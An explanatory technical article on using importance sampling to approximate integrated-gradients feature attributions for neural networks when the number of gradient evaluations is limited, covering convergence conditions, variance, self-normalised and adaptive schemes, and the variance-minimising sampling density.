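# Importance sampling for integrated gradients under a limited gradient budget

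## What do integrated gradients compute, and what does a gradient budget limit?

Integrated gradients (IG) explains a single output of a neural network by assigning a number to every feature of the input, such as a pixel, a coordinate of a word's embedding or a property of an atom. These numbers add up to the difference between the network's output on that input and its output on a neutral reference, such as a black image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method and tried it on image, text and chemistry models. The exact numbers are integrals along a line between the two inputs, and users approximate them by evaluating the network's gradient at a finite number of points. Importance sampling, a standard statistical technique for approximating integrals, draws these points at random, more often where the contribution to the integral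 is largest, and divides each value by the sampling density at that point to avoid biasing the result. In IG, it is meant to give a more accurate explanation from the same number of gradients.

### Attribution, and the trouble with a single gradient

The network is a function $F$ that turns $n$ input numbers into one output number, such as the score for the class "fireboat". Feature attribution divides that output among the $n$ inputs, which can help with debugging. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, and noticed that several atoms in one molecule had identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. They traced this to the architecture, which did not fully combine the features of atoms with those of atom pairs.

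The gradient of $F$ is the list of its $n$ partial derivatives. Each one is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of coefficients, and each coefficient times its feature value is what that feature adds to the output. The obvious extension to a neural network is to multiply each partial derivative at the input by its feature value.

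This fails because a gradient is local. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is $z$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise. $f$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then saturates, staying at 1 for larger $x$. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ no credit, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises $f$ by 1.

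The outputs of large networks flatten out in the same way. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) faded a plain grey image into a photograph of a harvester and recorded the harvester score of Inception-v3, an image classifier. The score climbed over the first third of the fade and then stayed nearly constant, so the gradient at the finished photograph is taken where the score is almost flat. Explaining a probability instead of a raw score can make this worse. The softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, multiplies the gradient of the class score by $p(1-p)$, which goes to zero as the probability $p$ approaches 1.

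### The definition, and why the attributions add up

IG uses gradients from the whole way between the two inputs. Write $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline, the reference input at which the path starts. A path position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the straight line, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 1. The path gradient $h(\alpha)$ is a vector with one entry per feature:

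$$h_i(\alpha) = (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr), \qquad \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha .$$

In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, $h(\alpha)$ equals 2 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that. Its integral is 1, which is the full change in the output.

That agreement holds in general, and the chain rule shows why. As $\alpha$ increases, every feature moves at the constant rate $x_i - x'_i$, so the output moves at the rate

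$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr) = \sum_{i=1}^n (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{i=1}^n h_i(\alpha).$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 shows that the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness. It requires $F to be continuous, with partial derivatives that jump only on a negligible set of points. Networks made of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition.

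Completeness constrains the sum of the entries of $h(\alpha)$ but barely constrains their individual sizes. Where the output is flat, the entries must sum to zero, but they can still be large if positive and negative entries cancel. Miglani and colleagues measured this effect by cutting the path where the class score had first covered 90% of its total change, so the attributions from beyond the cut sum to only 10% of that change. Over 2,500 ImageNet photographs, the attribution vector from beyond the cut was on average about 2.5 times as long as the one from before it for Inception-v3, 1.8 times for ResNet-50 and 1.7 times for VGG-19. Individual gradients were smaller beyond the cut, where the output was nearly flat, but that part of the path was longer. For Inception-v3, the cut fell at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. Computing gradients only where the output changes can therefore make the attributions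 of individual pixels badly wrong.

### From an integral to a sum

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ positions. Sundararajan and colleagues use a right Riemann sum, with evenly spaced positions and equal weights:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m h_i\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\right).$$

Other fixed rules, such as the trapezoidal rule, have the same form but use different positions or weights. Papers usually call $m$ the number of steps.

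In the one-variable example, the sum is $1 - 1/m$ when the number of steps $m$ is odd, so five steps give 0.8 where the true value is 1, and it takes 21 steps to get within 5%. All of that error comes from a single jump in $h$. A deep network with many ReLUs can have many such jumps along the path, at positions that vary between inputs.

The completeness gap is the difference between the sum of the estimated attributions and $F(x) - F(x')$. Checking it takes only two further evaluations of $F$. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that, for Riemann sums, the gap equals the numerical error in integrating the summed path gradient, although errors in separate features can cancel in that sum.

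### What one gradient costs

The gradient budget $m$ is the maximum number of gradient evaluations a user can run for one explanation. How much this limit matters in practice depends on how much compute a gradient takes relative to a forward pass, which is one ordinary run of the network.

Backpropagation runs the network forward once, stores the intermediate values, and then applies the chain rule backward from the output to obtain all $n$ partial derivatives in one sweep. Finite differences would be impractical because they require changing each feature in turn and rerunning the network, which takes $n + 1$ runs, or about 150,000 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, states that computing all $n$ partial derivatives takes at most a constant times the work of evaluating the function, however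 large $n$ is. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts that constant below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. In its timing test on a function of 50 variables, computing the gradient took 1.96 times as long as evaluating the function, compared with 28.6 times for finite differences.

*All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from How To Scale Your Model, counts the operations in a neural network layer that multiplies its incoming values by a weight matrix. The forward pass takes one matrix product, and the backward pass takes two of the same size, one for the gradient of the weights and one for the gradient of the incoming values, which the earlier layers need. The research group Epoch AI likewise finds that in training a backward pass typically takes twice as much computation as a forward pass, with a range from one to three times.

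Those ratios are for training, but IG doesn't change the weights, so it can skip the weight product. The backward pass then takes about as much compute as the forward pass, and one gradient takes roughly as much as two forward passes. A program that computes the weight gradients anyway uses about as much as three. The attention step of a language model is an exception, because it multiplies two sets of incoming values together and the backward pass needs both products. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention dominates the compute only for texts longer than about 64,000 tokens in a large model.

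Each step takes as much computation as two forward passes, so 300 steps take as much as 600 ordinary predictions. The user can run the points of a fixed rule in parallel, since no point depends on another. This shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the arithmetic. It also uses more memory, because the backward pass needs the stored values for every point in the batch.

### How many steps people use

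Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral. They advised developers to check that the attributions roughly add up and to raise $m$ if they do not. For a translation model they needed 100 to 1,000 steps because, they said, the network was highly nonlinear. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) still relied on this guidance, using 300 steps for image classifiers and citing the 5% finding as the reason.

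Recent work uses a much wider range of step counts. At the low end, four steps recovered 99.42% of a predicted temperature shift in *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining Earth-system models, and 64 steps recovered 99.99%. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) uses 64 steps to divide an output change among routes through an image network. Compared with a 512-step reference, the error in a single route's contribution was at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. When a few evenly spaced points are this accurate, choosing the points more carefully can add little accuracy.

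Other models need more steps. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) applies IG to two networks that predict properties of porous crystals. For the harder of the two, 96.4% of the crystals had a completeness gap within 5% at 256 steps, and 99.2% did at 512. The extra 256 gradients per crystal therefore brought only another 2.8% of the crystals within 5%.

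Integrated gradients can take thousands of gradient computations on language models. In *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Wang and Atanasova (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500 steps on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They chose 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly. Their procedure computes a separate attribution for every token in the answer, so a five-token answer at 500 steps takes 2,500 gradients.

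Averaging over baselines multiplies the cost again. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, explained a language model's uncertainty about an answer by comparing the prompt with 128 reference prompts, each of which needs a path of its own. They used 512 points on 123 of the paths and 2,048 on the other five:

$$123 \times 512 + 5 \times 2{,}048 = 73{,}216$$

gradients for one explained input, or the arithmetic of some 146,000 forward passes. Using 2,048 points on every path would have taken 262,144 gradients. They did not run that version, so nobody knows how much accuracy the cheaper allocation gave up.

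### Path, target and estimator

Behind any published IG value stand three separate decisions, and papers on "better" integrated gradients often change more than one of them at once.

The path and baseline determine which output difference is explained and how credit for it is divided among the features. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that any path that moves each feature from its baseline value to its input value without reversing direction gives complete attributions, and that different paths can give different ones. Their example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. The straight-line path gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller value along the path. Changing one variable at a time and averaging over the two possible orders gives half the credit to each. Both attributions sum to 1, the output difference, so completeness does not determine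 which to use.

The integral can be estimated accurately even when the baseline is unsuitable. In one test case from Achara and colleagues, adding a diagnostic test result to a medical prompt lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To use the prompt without the result as a baseline, they had to pad and align it to the same length. Measured from this altered baseline, the uncertainty rose by 0.00264. The attributions summed to 0.00265, which closely matches that rise, but the rise no longer had much to do with the effect of adding the test result.

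The target integral is the exact quantity that an estimate approaches as $m$ grows. Even with the path and baseline fixed, the integrand can be something other than $h$. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) discusses versions that multiply the path gradient by a weight $g(\alpha)$ before integrating, and notes that the attributions then generally stop adding up to the output change. The Split IG of Miglani and colleagues is one such version, which keeps the path up to their 90% cut and drops the rest. For Inception-v3, the resulting attributions had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with full IG (1 would mean the same direction). They also did better on a test that removes the highest- and lowest-ranked pixels and measures the effect on the score, and they were less sensitive to noise in the image. Those may be good reasons to prefer the truncated integral, but it is a different target, so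 computing more gradients will not make the estimate converge to IG.

The estimator is the rule that picks the $m$ positions and their weights once the path, the baseline and the target are fixed. A Riemann sum is one such rule and importance sampling is another. A correct importance sampler evaluates the gradients at different points without changing what the explanation means. To do this, it must divide each sampled gradient by the sampling density. Without that division, crowding points into one stretch of the path gives an estimate of a weighted integral, which changes the target. *Re-calibrating Feature Attributions for Model Interpretation* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) describes the points that several existing methods use as samples for a Monte Carlo estimate (an average over random points). The paper's own method changes more than the estimator, because it looks for a new reference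 and keeps only the points on a new, non-linear path.

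## How does importance sampling work on a path, and when does the sample mean converge?

A user can also choose the path positions at random. The simplest version draws $m$ positions independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 and averages the path gradients found there:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m h_i(\alpha_k), \qquad \alpha_k \sim \text{uniform on } [0,1].$$

This is the plain Monte Carlo method. It works because IG is the average height of $h_i$ over the interval, and the average over a random sample estimates the average over the whole. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) lists unbiasedness and consistency among the desirable properties of such an estimator. If an estimator is unbiased, the results of repeating the whole procedure many times centre on the true integral. A consistent estimator approaches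 the true integral within a single run as $m$ grows. Neither property implies the other. For example, an estimator that uses only the first of the $m$ draws is unbiased but not consistent, because it doesn't improve as $m$ grows.

In the one-variable example with baseline 0 and input 2, $h$ is 2 up to $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 on the plateau after it. Each uniform draw is equally likely to return 2 or 0, so about half the gradients are computed on the plateau.

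### The estimator for a chosen density

Importance sampling draws the positions from a density $q$ of the user's choice and divides each path gradient by the density at its position:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^m \frac{h_i(\alpha_k)}{q(\alpha_k)}, \qquad \alpha_k \sim q.$$

This is the sample-mean estimator, and $1/q(\alpha_k)$ is the importance weight. If $q$ is 3 at some position, draws land near it three times as often as uniform ones would, and each counts for a third as much. The proof that the estimator is unbiased takes two lines:

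$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{h_i(\alpha_k)}{q(\alpha_k)}\right] = \int_0^1 \frac{h_i(\alpha)}{q(\alpha)}\,q(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)\,d\alpha = \mathrm{IG}_i,$$

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr] = \frac{1}{m}\cdot m \cdot \mathrm{IG}_i = \mathrm{IG}_i .$$

To draw from $q$ on an interval, we take a uniform random number $u$ and find the position below which $q$ has total probability $u$. For $q(\alpha) = 2\alpha$, that position is $\sqrt{u}$. Each gradient gives all $n$ entries of $h$, so we can use the same draws and weights for every feature. The estimated attributions add up to $F(x) - F(x')$ on average over repeated runs, but a single run will usually have a completeness gap.

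Another name for $q$ is the importance function. Kloek and van Dijk (1978), in *Bayesian Estimates of Equation System Parameters*, used one to fit a small model of a national economy with three unknown parameters. They first drew parameter values uniformly from the unit cube. Only 2% of the draws landed where the integrand exceeded 13.6% of its peak, so a few points determined the result. They estimated that 1% accuracy for the first parameter would take 510,000 uniform draws, but only 40,000 from an importance function based on the first round's results. A path has one dimension, and most path gradients are less sharply peaked than their integrand, so the saving on a typical network should be less than twelvefold.

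### The density must cover the path

The proof cancels $q$ against $1/q$, which works only where $q$ is positive. Owen (2013) states in *Importance Sampling* that $q$ must be positive wherever the integrand is non-zero and may be zero elsewhere. IG has one integrand per feature, so $q$ must be positive at every position where at least one feature has a non-zero path gradient.

In the one-variable example, let $q$ be uniform on the first half of the path, so that $q = 2$ there and 0 beyond. Every draw returns $2/2 = 1$, the exact answer, and skipping the plateau is harmless because $h$ is zero on it. Now let $q$ be uniform on the first quarter, with $q = 4$. Every draw returns $2/4 = 0.5$, which is half the correct value, and more draws won't change the estimate. Because the draws have no spread, a user who judged accuracy by their scatter would conclude that the estimate was exact.

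On a real network, a sampling density that is zero wherever the class score is flat can skip nonzero gradients, because the score can stay flat while large pixel gradients cancel each other out. The estimate then converges to a truncated integral, as in Split IG. If the score were exactly flat on the skipped stretch, the completeness gap would still shrink to zero while the individual attributions converged to wrong values.

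A density can be very small on the plateau without breaking this condition. It then converges to the right target, possibly very slowly.

### The path gradient must be integrable

Suppose $q$ covers the path. The strong law of large numbers says that the average of independent draws from one distribution converges to its mean, with probability 1, provided the mean absolute value is finite. Here that value is

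$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{h_i(\alpha_k)}{q(\alpha_k)}\right| = \int_0^1 |h_i(\alpha)|\,d\alpha ,$$

and $q$ has dropped out. So the sample mean converges to IG for every density that covers the path, however badly chosen, as long as $|h_i|$ has a finite integral. Geweke (1994), in *Monte Carlo Simulation and Numerical Integration*, calls this result "remarkable for its weakness", since it needs no upper limit on the ratio $h/q$.

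If the integral doesn't exist, no choice of density $q$ can make the sample mean converge to a finite value. For example, $F(x) = \ln x$ with baseline 0 and input 1 gives $h(\alpha) = 1/\alpha$. The output at the baseline is minus infinity, so there is no finite change to divide among the features. The sample mean drifts upward without limit, and $q$ affects only the pattern of the drift.

Convergence with probability 1 gives no rate. A user with 50 gradients to spend gets little from a guarantee about what happens eventually.

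### The weighted path gradient must have a finite variance

For the accuracy at a given $m$, the quantity to look at is the variance, the expected squared distance of the estimate from its mean. Owen's theorem gives it as

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr) = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{m}, \qquad \sigma_i^2 = \int_0^1 \frac{h_i(\alpha)^2}{q(\alpha)}\,d\alpha - \mathrm{IG}_i^2 .$$

If the integral of $h_i^2/q$ is finite, the typical error is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many gradients. The central limit theorem also applies, so for large $m$ the error is approximately normal with that standard deviation, which justifies the usual error bars. Koopman and Shephard (2002), in *Testing the assumptions behind the use of importance sampling*, note that a finite variance is both necessary and sufficient for the theorem in this form.

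The $1/\sqrt{m}$ convergence rate doesn't depend on smoothness. A path gradient that jumps at a hundred ReLU boundaries has the same rate as a smooth one, though its $\sigma_i$ may be larger. Kloek and van Dijk considered this a main attraction of the method, because error bounds for fixed rules usually assume some smoothness.

They also turned the formula into a required number of draws, and the same arithmetic applies to IG. To get one attribution within 5% of its true value with 95% confidence takes about

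$$m = \left(\frac{1.96}{0.05}\right)^2 \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mathrm{IG}_i^2} \approx 1{,}540\,\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\mathrm{IG}_i^2}$$

gradients. With uniform draws in the one-variable example, $\sigma$ and IG are both 1, so the answer is about 1,540. A density that cut $\sigma$ to a fifth would bring it down to about 60. For a feature whose attribution is close to zero the ratio explodes, and a 5% relative error is the wrong thing to ask for.

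The choice of $q$ can greatly help or hurt the estimate. Let $F(x) = \sqrt{x}$ with baseline 0 and input 1. Then $h(\alpha) = 1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, which integrates to 1, but the integral of $h^2 = 1/(4\alpha)$ diverges, so uniform sampling has infinite variance. If we instead sample from $q(\alpha) = 1/(2\sqrt{\alpha})$, $h/q$ equals 1 at every draw. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, lists integrands with such singularities among the standard uses of importance sampling. The density that minimises variance also follows the size of $h$.

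### A mean that converges with infinite variance

The opposite failure needs only a linear model. Let $F(x) = x$ with baseline 0 and input 1, so that $h(\alpha) = 1$ everywhere and a single gradient at any position gives the exact attribution. Now draw the positions from $q(\alpha) = 2\alpha$, which favours the end near the input. This $q$ is zero at the single point $\alpha = 0$, which no draw ever hits, so coverage holds. The weighted value of a draw is $w = 1/(2\alpha)$, and

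$$\mathbb{E}[w] = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[w^2] = \int_0^1 \frac{1}{2\alpha}\,d\alpha = \infty .$$

The sample mean converges to 1, but its variance is infinite for every $m$ because of rare draws near the baseline, where the weight $w$ is very large. The weight exceeds $t$ when $\alpha < 1/(2t)$, which has probability $1/(4t^2)$. In a run of 100 draws, there is about a 6% chance that some weight exceeds 20, which adds at least 0.2 to the mean, and a 1% chance that one exceeds 50, which adds at least 0.5. Most runs miss these draws and give a mean a little below 1.

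Statisticians describe such tails with a shape number $k$: the probability of exceeding $t$ falls like $t^{-1/k}$, and here $k = 1/2$. According to a guest post on R-bloggers (2015), the variance exists when $k < 1/2$, but only the mean exists when $1/2 \le k < 1$. (Koopman and Shephard's test counts $k = 1/2$ as having a finite variance, which is wrong for this example.) Because $k$ is right at the border, the error shrinks only slightly more slowly than it would with a finite variance. With $m$ draws it shrinks like $\sqrt{\ln m / m}$, so a hundred times as many draws reduces it about sevenfold instead of tenfold.

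The error shrinks more slowly with steeper densities. With $q(\alpha) = 3\alpha^2$, the mean still converges to 1, but the error shrinks only like $m^{-1/3}$, so reducing it tenfold takes a thousand times as many gradients. In general, if $q$ falls to zero like $\alpha^s$ near an end of the path where $h$ isn't zero, the variance is finite for $s < 1$ and infinite for $s \ge 1$. A density proportional to $\sqrt{\alpha}$ therefore gives finite variance.

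Mixing in some of the uniform density removes the problem. With 10% uniform and 90% of the bad density, $q(\alpha) = 0.1 + 1.8\alpha$, no weight can exceed 10, and

$$\sigma^2 = \int_0^1 \frac{d\alpha}{0.1 + 1.8\alpha} - 1 = \frac{\ln 19}{1.8} - 1 \approx 0.64 .$$

This variance is finite, but still much higher than that of uniform sampling, which is zero on this model. A defensive mixture of this kind prevents infinite variance, but the estimator can still be poor if the density is poorly chosen.

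Infinite variance also occurs in applied work. Geweke (1989), in *Bayesian Inference in Econometric Models Using Monte Carlo Integration*, gave conditions for convergence and for trustworthy error estimates, but Koopman and Shephard complain that later econometrics papers in effect assumed the variance condition held. They tested it on a model of daily S&P 100 stock index returns, which involves an integral over 2,516 dimensions. All three of their tests, run on 100,000 simulated weights, rejected finite variance, and two of the three also rejected it for a richer version of the model.

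In thousands of dimensions, a user has to infer the tail of the weight distribution from simulated weights like this. On a path, $q$ is a function of one variable, so the user can usually read its smallest value from the formula or a plot.

### What networks do to these conditions

Ordinary networks satisfy the conditions on $h$. A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces, so its gradient takes finitely many values along any line. With smooth activations such as sigmoids, the gradient is continuous on the closed segment from baseline to input, and therefore bounded there. In both cases $|h_i|$ is bounded, so $|h_i|$ and $h_i^2$ have finite integrals and uniform sampling has finite variance.

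That leaves the density as the usual culprit. The lecture notes of Whiteley, in *Lecture 3*, give a sufficient condition that fits the path well: a bounded region, an integrand with an upper limit, and a sampling density with a positive lower limit. If $q(\alpha) \ge c > 0$ everywhere on the path, then

$$\int_0^1 \frac{h_i(\alpha)^2}{q(\alpha)}\,d\alpha \;\le\; \frac{1}{c}\int_0^1 h_i(\alpha)^2\,d\alpha ,$$

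which is finite for every feature at once. The user doesn't need to know anything about $h$ to check this, only the minimum of $q$. The bound can still be large. A network with a very steep stretch on the path has a finite variance that no realistic budget will tame.

In a few models, the gradient is unbounded somewhere on the path. If a network takes the square root or logarithm of an input feature and the baseline sets that feature to zero, this happens at the start of the path, as in the $\sqrt{x}$ and $\ln x$ examples. It can also happen where a model divides by the length of a vector and that length reaches zero, but most implementations of normalisation layers prevent this by adding a small constant to the denominator.

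Kinks usually affect neither the integral nor its sampled estimate. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so $h$ is undefined wherever some unit's input is exactly zero. The line usually crosses these boundaries at finitely many points, which contribute nothing to the integral and which a random draw hits with probability zero.

The exception is a path that runs along a kink. For $F(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the two features stay equal the whole way, so the ReLU's input is always zero and $F$ has no ordinary gradient anywhere on the path. This can occur in ordinary image models. An edge detector without a bias term computes such a difference, and it sits exactly on its kink when the baseline is black and the image patch under it has uniform brightness.

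The software still returns a number, because the common libraries set the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. This gives both features an attribution of 0, whereas setting the derivative to 1 would give them $+1$ and $-1$. The sample mean converges in both cases, but its limit depends on the convention. A completeness check can't distinguish the two results, since both sum to the true output change of zero. The same holds in larger networks, because a unit whose input stays constant along the path contributes nothing to the summed path gradient, whatever slope the software assigns it.

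### Why the density has to be over positions

With two or more features, a sampling distribution concentrated on the path can't be described by an ordinary density over input space, even one that is high near the path and low elsewhere. The probability that a density gives to a region is its integral over the region's volume, and the path is a line, which has zero volume. A point drawn from any such density therefore misses the path with probability 1.

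Concentrating the density near the path doesn't help. To keep all the probability within a distance $r$ of the path, the density has to grow like $r^{-(n-1)}$ as $r$ shrinks. In the limit it is infinite on the path and zero elsewhere, so there is no finite $q$ to divide by.

Stopping short of that limit changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a user draws a position on the path and then adds independent noise to each of the 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with a standard deviation of 1% of the brightness range. Each value barely changes, but the point moves about $0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 3.9$ times the brightness range away from the path. Averages over such points estimate an integral over a tube around the line, which may be a reasonable target but is different from IG.

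So $q$ has to be a density over $\alpha$. Each sample is a single number between 0 and 1, which the formula $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ maps to a point exactly on the line. Any claim that path samples converge to IG, including the one by Yang and colleagues, needs a density over $\alpha$.

The density's units also matter. A density specified per unit of distance through input space equals $q$ divided by the path's length, so dividing by it multiplies every attribution by that length. For a uniform mid-grey image of that size and a black baseline, the attributions would be 194 times too large. Their ranking would look normal, but the completeness gap would be very large.

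### Weights that the user normalises afterwards

Sometimes a user knows the shape of the density but not its scale: a function $\tilde q = c\,q$ whose constant $c$ nobody has computed. Self-normalised importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, so that $c$ cancels:

$$\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_i = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^m h_i(\alpha_k)/\tilde q(\alpha_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^m 1/\tilde q(\alpha_k)} .$$

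Divided by $m$, the numerator converges to $\mathrm{IG}_i/c$ and the denominator to $1/c$, so the ratio converges to $\mathrm{IG}_i$. It is consistent but biased, because the mean of a ratio isn't the ratio of the means. With $m = 1$ the weight cancels completely and the estimate is the raw path gradient at a position drawn from $q$, as if the user had never reweighted at all. Whiteley gives the leading term for larger $m$. With $w = 1/q$, the bias is approximately

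$$\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i\,\mathrm{Var}(w) - \mathrm{Cov}(w,\, w h_i)}{m} .$$

For $F(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1, $h(\alpha) = 2\alpha$ and IG is 1. With $m$ gradients sampled from $q(\alpha) = 0.5 + \alpha$, the self-normalized estimate has a bias of about $0.2/m$. At 20 gradients, the bias is about 1% and the typical random error is 14%, so the bias hardly matters.

The variance is the more serious problem. Multiplied by $m$, it is 0.10 for the ordinary weighted estimator in this example, 0.33 for uniform sampling and about 0.39 for the self-normalised version, so normalising the weights makes the estimator slightly worse than uniform sampling. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, show that for large $m$, no density brings $m$ times the self-normalised estimator's variance below $\bigl(\int_0^1 |h_i - \mathrm{IG}_i|\,d\alpha\bigr)^2$.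 That bound is 0.25 here, while the ordinary estimator's variance can reach zero.

Owen (2025), in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*, points to strategies that avoid the variance floor by estimating the numerator and the denominator separately. On a path, the denominator is already known, because it is the length of the interval from 0 to 1. The user can therefore use the ordinary estimator after computing $c$, a one-dimensional integral of $\tilde q$ that requires no gradients if $\tilde q$ is a formula or a table of bar heights.

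Self-normalising helps when $h$ is nearly constant. In the linear example with $q = 2\alpha$, the numerator and denominator are identical, so the ratio is exactly 1 in every run, even though the weights have infinite variance.

Self-normalisation also needs stricter coverage, with $q$ positive on the entire path, even where $h$ is zero. In the one-variable example, a density uniform on the first half gave exactly 1 with ordinary weights. With self-normalised weights it gives 2, because the ratio averages $h$ over only the first half instead of the whole path.

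### Changing the density during sampling

The user rarely knows a good density in advance, but can try to learn one from the gradients already computed. Kloek and van Dijk did this in two rounds. An adaptive scheme may use many rounds, each sampling from a density that depends on all earlier rounds.

Owen and Zhou explain why this dependence needn't cause bias. Given the results of all earlier rounds, the next round's density is fixed, so if it covers the path, the two-line proof applies and the round's estimate is unbiased. Because this is true whatever the earlier rounds contained, it is also true on average over them. The rounds are dependent, but their errors are uncorrelated, so the variances add as they would for independent samples. If every round's density stays above the same positive constant $c$, the equally weighted average of all $m$ draws has variance at most $\frac{1}{cm}\int_0^1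 h_i^2\,d\alpha$, and it converges to IG however the densities are adapted.

The argument requires the user to divide each gradient by the density used to sample it, and to decide how much each round counts before seeing the results. Dividing a first-round gradient by the improved second-round density instead gives an expected value of $\int h_i\,q_1/q_2\,d\alpha$, which is a different integral.

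The ideal weights for combining unbiased estimates are inversely proportional to their variances, but estimating those variances from the draws breaks the second rule. In the one-variable example, a round of four uniform draws has a 1 in 16 chance of landing entirely on the plateau. Such a round gives an attribution of 0 with an estimated variance of 0, so the formula gives this useless round unlimited weight. Owen and Zhou describe a subtler version of the problem for skewed data. Rounds that miss the rare large values have both a low estimate and a low estimated variance, so they get more weight and the combined estimate is too small.

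The proposed alternative weights round $k$ in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, regardless of the data. With four rounds, the weights are 16%, 23%, 28% and 33%. If the variance per round falls like $k^{-y}$ for some unknown $y$ between 0 and 1, the combined variance is at most 12.5% above that of the best possible weights. Stopping as soon as the completeness gap looks small can also bring back bias, because the number of draws then depends on their values, a case the proof does not cover.

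More elaborate schemes lose some of these guarantees. For example, adaptive multiple importance sampling uses later rounds to recompute the weights of earlier draws. According to Owen's 2018 lectures, this makes an unbiased estimate hard to obtain.

A scheme can also satisfy every condition and still give a poor estimate at the sample sizes people use. Geweke points out that draws are least likely where $q$ is small, so an adaptive sampler gets the least information about those places. Owen's lectures include an example with two separate regions that contribute equally to the answer. An adaptive method ran for 10 rounds of 1,000 draws, moved its density towards one region and returned about half the true value, even though its density was positive everywhere and the estimator was therefore formally sound. The same could happen on a path if a network had two steep stretches and an early round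 happened to find only one.

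## Which importance function gives the lowest variance for all features at once?

Anyone adapting a density needs to know which density to adapt it towards, and the variance formula answers this:

$$\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr) = \frac{1}{m}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{h_i^2}{q}\,d\alpha - \mathrm{IG}_i^2\right].$$

The mean square of a single weighted draw $h_i/q$ is $\int h_i^2/q$, because one factor of $q$ cancels. This is the only term in the variance that depends on $q$, so the best density for feature $i$ is the one that minimizes it.

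### The best density for one feature

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality sets a lower limit on that integral. For any two functions, $\left(\int ab\right)^2 \le \int a^2 \int b^2$, with equality only when one is a multiple of the other. With $a = |h_i|/\sqrt q$ and $b = \sqrt q$, and because $q$ integrates to 1,

$$\left(\int_0^1 |h_i|\,d\alpha\right)^2 \le \int_0^1 \frac{h_i^2}{q}\,d\alpha .$$

Equality holds when $q$ is proportional to $|h_i|$. That is the best density for feature $i$, and the variance it leaves is

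$$\frac{1}{m}\left[\left(\int_0^1 |h_i|\,d\alpha\right)^2 - \mathrm{IG}_i^2\right].$$

If $h_i$ never changes sign, the two terms are equal and the variance is zero. Every draw then returns exactly $\mathrm{IG}_i$, so a single gradient would be enough, as with $F(x) = \sqrt x$ and $q = 1/(2\sqrt\alpha)$. However, the constant needed to normalise this density is the integral the user wants to estimate, as Llorente and Martino (2025) point out in *Optimality in importance sampling*.

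If $h_i$ changes sign, its positive and negative parts cancel in $\mathrm{IG}_i$ but not in $\int |h_i|$, so no choice of $q$ brings the variance to zero.

### One density for all features

If each feature had its own density, each would need a separate run, and that run would use only one entry of every gradient it computed. So all the features have to share one density, and "lowest variance" has to be defined for all of them together.

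The usual choice is the sum of the variances. For an unbiased estimator, this is the expected squared distance between the estimated attribution vector and the true one. Adding up the single-feature formulas gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{Var}\bigl(\widehat{\mathrm{IG}}_i\bigr) = \frac{1}{m}\left[\int_0^1 \frac{\|h\|^2}{q}\,d\alpha - \|\mathrm{IG}\|^2\right], \qquad \|h\| = \sqrt{h_1^2 + \dots + h_n^2}.$$

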